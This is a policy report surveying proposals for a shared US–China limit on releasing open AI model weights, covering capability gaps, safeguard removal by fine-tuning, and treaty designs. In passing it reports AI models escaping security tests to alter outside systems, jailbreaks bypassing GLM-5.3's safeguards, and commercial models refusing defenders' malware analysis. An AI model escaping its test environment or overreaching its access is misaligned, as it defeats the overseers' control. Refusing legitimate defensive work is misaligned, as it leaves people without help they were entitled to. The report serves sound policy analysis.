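# Proposals for a shared US–China limit on releasing AI model weights

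## Open weights and the idea of a shared limit

Under a shared US–China limit on releasing AI model weights, both governments would stop developers in their own countries from publishing the most dangerous AI models for anyone to download. No such limit exists as of December 2026. Researchers, think tanks and companies have proposed versions ranging from a technical working group to a binding ban above a fixed threshold, though most proposals fall well short of a ban. The idea rests on the fact that a finished model is a file, so anyone with a copy of the file has the model.

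### What publishing the weights gives away

An AI language model is mechanically a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can then run the model. Training is the expensive part. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, the weights are the product of that training, so a person who copies them gets the model without paying to train it.

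An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", although the formal definition of open-source AI also requires details about the training data. Mozilla, a committed advocate of openness, checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none met this requirement. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models closed.

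The company behind a closed model can refuse a request, cut off a customer, tighten a safeguard overnight or withdraw the model. Much of the dispute over open models is about this control, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. A developer has no such control over a downloaded copy. In July 2026, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, tested a model by the Beijing company Z.ai. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and ran them on its own servers. Z.ai could not see what CAISI's staff asked the model because they never sent the company a query. A criminal group can also download the model and use it without Z.ai seeing its queries.

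The developer also cannot take the model back. Hugging Face could delete the model's page, but copies would remain on private disks, and anyone with a copy could post it again elsewhere.

Releasing the weights also weakens a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who holds the weights can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a little new data. Özcan and colleagues note that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the refusals by accident. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. Those tests used only prompts. CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because a person running the weights on their own machines can bypass the safeguards however well they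 hold up against prompts.

### How far the open models trail

Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models. The best overall in early December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI put its weights on Hugging Face in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot's main Chinese rivals are Z.ai and DeepSeek. The best American open model is Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December.

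*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones. It takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. As of 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released.

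Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives separate figures for general ability and for "cyber" (skill at finding and exploiting software flaws) in its running collection *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government testing body, covers only cyber. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

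| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Open model | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (level with GPT-5.2) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months (level with Claude Opus 4.6) |
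| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. Models tend to do better on public tests, whose questions may have leaked into the training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it acknowledges that poor hosting of the open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. All these figures exclude models that the closed labs have built but not released.

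The gap may be shrinking. AISI had measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. At its October launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarked that no open model had come so close to the frontier before. For a release limit, the exact number of months matters less than the order of magnitude. On any of these estimates, people can probably download a model that matches a closed American model's capabilities within a year.

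### Who uses open models, and what they get from them

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many different models, ranks those models by volume of text. Mozilla reports that in August 2026 eight of the top ten were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from China. The ranking covers only OpenRouter's own traffic, so it misses companies that buy directly from a closed lab. Other data also suggest that open models are widely used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the daily volume at Fireworks, a firm that runs open models for business customers, at more than 40 trillion tokens (word fragments), twice what OpenAI's service for developers was handling per day at the end of March. In Mozilla's own survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less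 likely to reach finished products, which Mozilla blames on poor tooling.

Price explains much of this, as Kimi K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 at launch. Permissive licensing also explains much of it. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, notes that DeepSeek's models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 carry a licence that lets users modify, redistribute and sell them. Beijing encourages the practice, and the China scholar Rogier Creemers told Zheng that China hopes to win overseas markets for its technology this way. A limit on release would therefore restrict something the Chinese leadership promotes.

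Open models have benefits besides lower cost. A hospital or a ministry can run an open model on its own machines and keep its data there, and no foreign company can switch the model off. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. Scientists can also examine the inner workings of an open model. There are few hard figures for the economic value of open models, so in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues had to infer it from studies of open science and open-source software.

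Open weights have also helped defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he had a broader worry about leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies.

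These benefits are not equally strong arguments against a limit. A cassava app runs on a small model that no proposal aimed at the most dangerous systems would restrict. The Hugging Face case is harder because the skills a model needs to study an attack are close to those it needs to mount one. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

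### Why restraint by one country fails

Suppose developers in country A build a model that can break into hospital networks, and they don't release its weights. Four months later, developers in country B publish the weights of an equally capable model, which criminals in any country can then use. A's developers have given up whatever they would have gained by publishing, and their restraint has only delayed the risk to hospitals by four months.

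In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues had reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's openly released GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber capabilities.

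The delay gave defenders with access to Mythos Preview time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the head start from one-sided restraint lasted only months, and its length depended on a company in Beijing. Chinese developers sometimes hold back voluntarily. Moonshot told the press that it had cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But each company makes that choice for itself. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when to release a model, so one developer may publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

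### The parts of a mutual release threshold

A release threshold is a stated limit above which developers may not publish a model's weights. It becomes a mutual release threshold when two rival states each commit to applying it to developers under their jurisdiction. The two states would have to settle five things.

In the strongest form of a shared limit, the United States and China would each promise that no developer in their territory will publish the weights of a model above an agreed threshold. A weaker promise might cover only testing before release, or warning the other government. Much of what people have proposed is of this weaker kind.

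The line determines which models the promise covers. It could be an amount of training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It could be a capability threshold, based on what a model can do in tests, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Or it could shift depending on what the rival has already published.

Someone then has to run the test. Since a downloader can strip out the safeguards, the natural choice for an open release is a worst-case test of what the model could do after a capable misuser had modified it. Testers do not routinely go this far. CAISI, for example, did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed.

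Each government has to enforce the limit on its own developers, because neither can fine a company in the other country. Each needs legal authority over its developers before they upload anything, and a way to convince the other government that it uses that authority.

A breach would be hard to remedy because published weights cannot be recalled, whereas a state that builds more missiles than a treaty allows can scrap the extra ones. If B breaches the limit, A can release a model of its own, impose a penalty or leave the arrangement, but none of these would undo the release. Most of the agreement's value therefore lies in preventing releases. A two-country threshold would also leave out developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, so the problem of one-sided restraint could return with a third country.

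The United States and China can discuss such terms in official talks between their governments (Track I) or in unofficial talks between their experts (Track II). Experts in Track II talks can explore a possible limit or test, but only the governments can commit to it.

### What a release threshold is not

Unlike a limit on training, a release threshold would let a developer train a model above the threshold, use it in-house and sell access to it, provided the weights stay private. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview would comply with such a rule.

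A ban on certain uses leaves the weights public and can be enforced only against misusers who can be found. Meta tried this with the licence for its open models, which prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this as evidence that such terms have little force.

A ban on using the rival's models, such as a rule keeping Chinese AI out of American government offices, applies to users in one country. It may address fears about spying or dependence, but it doesn't stop a ransomware gang in a third country from using weights it has already downloaded.

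## What researchers, companies and unofficial dialogues have proposed

Most published proposals for US–China cooperation on AI call for the two governments to talk, to compare how they test models, or to agree on what a developer should do before a release. A few would make testing compulsory, and one would also ban open models that fail. The most drastic, a draft treaty from 2025, would stop developers from training very capable models. None of these proposals spells out an agreement in which the United States and China each promise that nobody in their country will publish the weights of models above a set threshold.

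### A duty to test and a ban on release

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can find and exploit flaws in banking software. If the law only requires a test, the developer can run it, perhaps send the results to a government agency, and upload the weights the next day. Criminals can then download the model, although the test may have given banks a useful warning.

If the law requires a certificate, a developer must pass a test before publishing a model's weights. A developer that fails can keep the weights private, or try to remove the dangerous skill and take the test again. Moonshot says it voluntarily removed a skill of this kind before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A ban on releasing models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute would be stricter still, because removing a skill would not bring a model under the limit.

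A testing requirement limits releases only if failing the test has a consequence. Several of the proposals below don't include one, so the term "mandatory testing" can easily make them sound stricter than they are.

The effect of a rule also depends on which government makes it. The United States could require certificates for every model that American companies host or sell, including Chinese ones, without any commitment from the Chinese government. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to comply, but they could still publish an uncertified model on a site outside US jurisdiction. Under a mutual threshold, the Chinese government would have to stop them from doing so.

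### Talks without commitments

The least demanding proposal comes from MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the official AI dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start when they met in Beijing in May 2026 to be a regular exchange between technical experts from government agencies. Each side would describe how it tests models for a short list of dangers and how it reduces them, including hacking, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a binding treaty, and even shared norms, as goals.

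They expect restrictions on release to enter the talks "eventually", after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They would welcome joint work on making open models more secure, but oppose using the talks to push China away from publishing them.

The proposed model for any common understanding is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already supported this, so neither had to give anything up. The statement is a poor precedent for a release limit, because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models and would lose something they value.

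MacCarthy and Schonander take the idea of acting in parallel from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar case, arguing that each country will make its most important decisions at home and out of self-interest, but that talks can still show each side what safety practices the other follows. A separate Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) proposes testing for extreme risks as the first topic for talks and compares it to crash tests for cars. It also warns that the tests are immature and mostly not standardised, so the two governments have no agreed test to adopt.

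MacCarthy and Schonander contrast their plan with the views of Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden. They quote McGuire as wanting agreements that would constrain China's AI development, together with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". This portrayal of him as an advocate of mutual limits is only partly right. In the text they quote, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the May summit, McGuire says Beijing would probably refuse constraints on its AI development. He mentions modest constraints on the United States when he predicts that, if the American lead became very large, China would find it worthwhile to negotiate for even small limits on American capabilities.

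For now, McGuire wants a dialogue confined to safety, combined with much tighter controls on AI chip exports. He thinks the controls could stretch the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, which would give China a reason to sign an agreement and make it fear punishment if it cheated. He considers an effective agreement unattainable until then, and impossible to verify. The plan depends on a lead that has been hard to keep. By one measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the leading closed models in early December.

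McGuire writes that both countries have an interest in "preventing the release of AI models with certain dangerous capabilities". He never mentions open weights, and "release" can also mean putting a closed model on sale, so the phrase may not refer to a limit on releasing weights. His text supports an eventual safety agreement but leaves the terms open.

The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), drew up a more concrete agenda for talks planned for September. The think tank's main worry is loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts in harmful ways and people cannot stop it. It wants the two countries to discuss "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced models. It proposed five results for the September talks:

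1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat", as opposed to mere commercial competition, that would justify slowing down.
3. A regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on keeping AI under human control.
5. A joint statement by the two presidents.

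None of these would limit what anyone may publish. The fourth calls for publishing more safety research, and the think tank sees a possible benefit in Chinese developers building American safety research into their open-weight models.

The working group comes closest to a release limit. It would explore what Beijing meant by "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It would also have to deal with what many observers read as Beijing's terms for the talks. In a post, the state broadcaster CCTV asked whether Washington should investigate its own companies, publish its rules and require outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases. The Center for American Progress considers these conditions mostly met, because the US government temporarily forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market and an Illinois law will require independent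 audits from 2028. That seems generous to Washington, since CCTV asked for public rules and the think tank itself complains that the Trump administration has kept its testing framework secret.

### Shared expectations and standards

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), proposes more than an exchange of information. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods, expectations about testing before deployment, incident reporting, risk classification and "responsible release practices". A joint technical working group would meet regularly to exchange experience. For emergencies, Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies.

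Convergence here means the two governments would come to expect similar things of their developers. Xiao does not propose a law, threshold or penalty, or say what a responsible release would involve.

Xiao's article divides AI risks into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider social effects, and it puts release practices under malfunctions. The usual argument for restricting open weights, however, is about misuse. Xiao suggests other measures against misuse, such as a voluntary list of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, compatible watermarks for AI-generated content and cooperation against fraud. These measures govern how people use models they already have. Xiao also cites the Chinese open model's role in ending the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the two countries to cooperate.

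Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper put open weights at the centre of their proposal. Loke and Casper (2026), in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, published in The Wire China, describe a sequence that need not begin with a treaty:

- A bilateral working group of policy and technical experts, advised by leading developers in each country, would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice.
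- If that went well, its work could feed into shared standards for high-risk open-weight models.
- The same channel could later prepare the ground for "potential capability and risk red lines", which would apply to closed models as well as open ones.

Loke and Casper present red lines as a possible third step and do not demand a ban. A mutual release threshold could be one of these red lines, but they do not say where the lines would be drawn or what crossing one would mean. A red line could forbid publishing a model's weights or building the model in the first place.

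They give two reasons for starting with open models. First, both governments want such models to succeed, and a serious incident would bring a public backlash in both countries. Second, researchers anywhere can download an open model and check whether it meets a standard, without special access or blind trust in the other side.

The argument about verification holds only once the weights are public. Compliance with a release limit has to be checked earlier, while the weights are still on the developer's servers and outsiders can no more inspect them than they can a closed model's. Public weights would help the two governments compare their testing methods on models already in circulation and would reveal a breach quickly, but they would not help either government prevent one.

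Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and standards that "establish clear thresholds for open release". A US–China agreement could use such a threshold as its limit, but the two governments would still have to promise to enforce it.

### Compulsory testing before release

In September 2026 the two governments acted on one of the milder ideas by agreeing to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Gilad Abiri calls this a good first step in an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US–China AI dialogue: what should be discussed next", 2026). However, a system for reporting incidents is useful only after something has gone wrong. Abiri argues that the logical next topic is what a developer must do before releasing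 a powerful system.

That shifts the focus from what governments tell each other to what they require of companies. The shift matters more for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall published weights, so developers have to meet any government requirements before release.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for a legal duty in July 2026. At the time, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Many technology companies had signed a letter defending open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that barring American businesses from Chinese models would do nothing to stop terrorists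 or criminals.

He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed". The tests would take place before release and check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it reliably acts as its developers intend (alignment). He spoke well of industry proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese Communist Party would have to be "on board". He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks with AI.

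Amodei's rule would initially treat open and closed models alike, but might treat them differently after testing. He wants tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He suspects that the results for biology may be unfavourable to open models, because an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a pandemic virus while defenders would need years to respond. A fair test could therefore lead a government to let a developer sell access to a model but not publish its weights.

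But Amodei does not say that a government should do this. His statement contains no threshold, no testing body and no consequence for a model that fails. It also does not explain how Beijing would come to join. In the same text, he asks Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China and to act against Chinese companies' large-scale distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain from tighter rules on open competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of any testing rule it supports, though a rule covering all capable models would bind Anthropic as well.

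### Certification, and a ban on models that fail

MacCarthy had modest aims for the official talks, but he published a more ambitious plan on the same day as his article with Schonander. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set standards for three risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test each model against the standards and certify those that passed. The scheme would cover every AI model, including Chinese open-weight models. The US government could enforce it by requiring sites that distribute models to check for a certificate before hosting an open-weight model from abroad.

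Most of this would be American law. China "might be encouraged" to adopt a similar system or to rely on the American one. The plan is consistent with MacCarthy's other article of that day because he expected the first official talks to produce only an exchange of information. He offered certification as an alternative to mutual bans, in which each country shuts out the other's models because it fears them. A certified Chinese model could stay on the American market and compete on price and quality.

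Beijing would probably reject the option of relying on the American system. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who accepts exchanges between the two countries on how to evaluate models. But Cai warns that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States alone had defined. A neutral standards body would partly answer this objection if Chinese experts helped to run it.

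A month later, MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) criticized the Trump administration's new review of advanced models, which was secretive, formally voluntary and apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy called this exclusion a mistake and gave the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy saw no sense in letting it skip the review simply because anyone would be able to download it.

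He then argued that safety reviews will be ineffective unless governments ban the models that fail them. His ban would apply to any model that failed, open or closed, and he still calls a blanket ban on open models "a terrible idea". Of all the authors here, he comes closest to asking for a release threshold, which would be the pass mark on the safety review.

MacCarthy addresses two objections. The first is that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards. He cites a case that supports this, in which a researcher asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that nobody treats this as a reason to have no safeguards.

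The reply justifies adding safeguards, but it does not answer the objection to the certificate. If auditors test only the version the developer releases, a model could pass and then become dangerous after a few minutes of modification. A worst-case test would address this problem, but MacCarthy does not ask for one.

The second objection is that a ban would hurt only law-abiding users, since criminals would find the weights anyway. MacCarthy compares this to the argument that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Most people get models from a few large sites and cloud companies, which American law can reach. He concedes that it cannot easily reach foreign developers and servers, so he wants cooperation, particularly with China. He suggests that Washington increase its bargaining power by making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market.

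That last idea is hard to reconcile with the article he wrote with Schonander, in which they said the official talks should involve no bargaining. In his August plan, MacCarthy proposes a release ban in American law and asks for Chinese help with "cooperative efforts at controlling dangerous AI models", but he does not say that Beijing should promise to stop its own developers from publishing such models.

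### Limits on development

Other proposals would apply earlier, while developers are still building the model. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the two countries to agree to slow AI development. He argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten trade to get a mutual deal. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors could check.

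The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects AI far smarter than humans to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council. The coalition would forbid training runs above a compute threshold low enough that some open models of 2025 would have exceeded it. It would approve and monitor runs between that threshold and a second, lower one, and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

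Inspectors would locate the world's AI chips, bring any large group of them into monitored facilities and check what they were doing. States would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The coalition could use sanctions against a country that broke the rules or stayed outside them and, if those failed, other means to disrupt that country's project. The restrictions might last for decades.

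The main text of the proposal sets no rule on publishing weights. It hardly needs one for new models above the line, because training them would be illegal. In that sense the treaty would be stricter than a release threshold, since it would ban such models even if their developers kept the weights private.

Scher and colleagues concede that their framework concentrates on preventing training, and it would do much less about dangerous weights that already exist. They want people to keep using current AI. But they write that if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control which models people run, which would require more invasive measures. Open weights would make this control harder, because copies may be on machines that no inspector has visited. A mutual release threshold could fill part of this gap if it took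 effect before such a model was public.

The MIRI researchers also expect that a pause by one country, or even two, would be only a temporary fix. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates concern training, but a release limit covering only two countries would face the same problem.

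Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and they suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency. The first stage would look much like the proposals from Xiao and from Loke and Casper.

### What the unofficial dialogues say in public

American and Chinese experts have been discussing AI risks unofficially for years. Writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, former US diplomat Jay Kimmel cited a count of 12 such Track II dialogues between China and the West. Most sessions are private, so outsiders know them through occasional reports, essays by participants and lists of suggested topics. A limit on publishing weights hardly appears in the material described here.

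The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, have run one of the longest of these dialogues. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds since October 2019. For much of that time, the dialogue's published work was about weapons. According to Brookings' 2024 account, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the participants agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI-enabled weapons need appropriate human oversight. They also began a glossary to help each side understand the other's terms, and its first six entries included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". The account does not cover who may publish a model.

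The dialogue has since turned to misuse by criminals and terrorists, which is much closer to the problem of open weights. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a Brookings collection of essays by the dialogue's members, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that the two countries agree on safety guidelines for deploying models, including limits on the information models give users about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Common guidelines would prevent what he calls "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious group looks for the least restrictive AI system in either country. Chan has elsewhere described such guidelines as nonbinding, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

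Safety arbitrage is a good description of why one country's restraint fails. But Chan's remedy would work mainly for closed models, because anyone who holds a model's weights can remove the limits it sets. To stop arbitrage among open models, the governments would need a common rule on which weights developers may publish, which Chan does not propose.

Replying to Chan in the same Brookings collection, the Chinese participant Qi Haotian supports shared baseline practices, such as guardrails on answers about chemical and biological topics. Qi wants cooperation to target clearly defined high-risk uses, and argues against "broad limitations on capability diffusion" because they could hold back poorer countries. That objection would rule out a release limit with a low threshold, but might not rule out one with a threshold high enough to cover only a few models. Sun Chenghao, another member of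 the Tsinghua team, shows a similar preference. In an essay for Xiao and colleagues, Sun wants the two countries to assess cross-border AI risks together and, separately, presents open-source technology as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

These essays give their authors' own views, and they cannot show whether participants discussed a release threshold in the closed sessions. In the podcast *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant, explains that the sessions are kept private so that experts can explore where policies might overlap while their governments keep "total deniability". Edelman and his colleague Ryan Hass talk about non-state actors getting hold of dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, but they do not mention open weights.

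Scientists from China, the United States and other countries have also met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) credited these meetings with identifying "red lines" that nobody should cross in developing or deploying advanced AI. Publishing weights is one way of deploying a model, so a red line on deployment could forbid an open release. But Guest and Williams suggested that experts still needed to agree on what complying with the red lines would mean in detail. Until they do, a government could endorse a red line without knowing which releases to stop.

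Guest and Williams wrote their list of topics for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organisation. They were looking for subjects that the two sides could discuss without teaching each other how to build more dangerous systems or revealing how advanced their own were. They call the spread of such knowledge "proliferation". Several of their suggestions touch on release:

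- They recommend discussing publication norms for AI research, meaning shared habits about what to publish and what to hold back. Explaining such a norm to a rival does not make it easier to evade.
- They mention structured access, in which outsiders can use a system but cannot obtain its code or weights. A release threshold would leave developers free to offer exactly this.
- They suggest exploring joint institutions against proliferation, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes, or the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports.

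In a footnote, Guest and Williams list "no unsafe open-sourcing" among the practices that would probably reduce proliferation. The phrase comes from a survey of experts on what AI developers should do. It is the most direct reference to restricting open releases in the Track II material here, but it only describes good conduct for a developer and does not define "unsafe". The survey's listed participants came only from Western institutions, so it does not show whether Chinese experts agree. Guest and Williams were unsure how much priority Beijing would give to keeping dangerous AI out of third countries.

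In a small poll, Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official US–China dialogues, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. The former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

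When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics were AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Biosecurity controls could include keeping some weights private, but the topic's name does not make this clear. The poll had only thirteen respondents, all Kimmel's own contacts or people they referred, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. It does suggest that people who have negotiated with China expect less from talks than people who study AI safety do.

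### The proposals compared

The table runs roughly from the weakest proposal to the strongest.

| Proposal | Main demand | Who would act | How binding | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026 | Exchange of testing and safety methods | Both governments | Not binding | Joint work on security; release limits only "eventually" |
| McGuire, May 2026 | Safety-only talks and tighter chip controls | US government first | No agreement for now | Not mentioned |
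| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | Five results, including a hotline and a working group | Both governments | Political statements | No limit; working group would explore "possible regulation" |
| Xiao, September 2026 | Similar expectations on testing and release | Both governments | Not binding | "Responsible release practices", undefined |
| Loke and Casper, June 2026 | Working group, then standards, then possible red lines | Both governments, with advice from developers | No treaty at the start | Central subject; a ban is possible at the last step |
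| Abiri in Caixin, November 2026 | Talks on what developers must do before release | Both governments, then developers | Duties on developers | Duties would apply to powerful systems |
| Amodei, for Anthropic, July 2026 | Testing of all sufficiently capable models | Developers worldwide, China's included | Mandatory test; no stated penalty for failing | Same test as closed models; rejects a ban on open weights |
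| MacCarthy, July 2026 | Certificate from an authorised auditor | Developers and hosting sites | Binding in the US; optional for China | No US hosting of foreign open models without a certificate |
| MacCarthy, August 2026 | Ban on models that fail their assessment | US government, with Chinese cooperation | Binding in the US | Ban on open models that fail |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Ban on training above a compute line | US and China first, then all states | Binding treaty with inspections and sanctions | No separate rule in the main text; models above the line would not exist |

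## Limits set by training compute, size or ranking

The MIRI treaty draft would ban models based on their training compute, regardless of what they can do. A release threshold could also use training compute, or it could use a model's parameter count or its place in public rankings. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed using all three measures together in a draft list of technologies whose export it would restrict. Officials can apply any of these measures without testing the model themselves.

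### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

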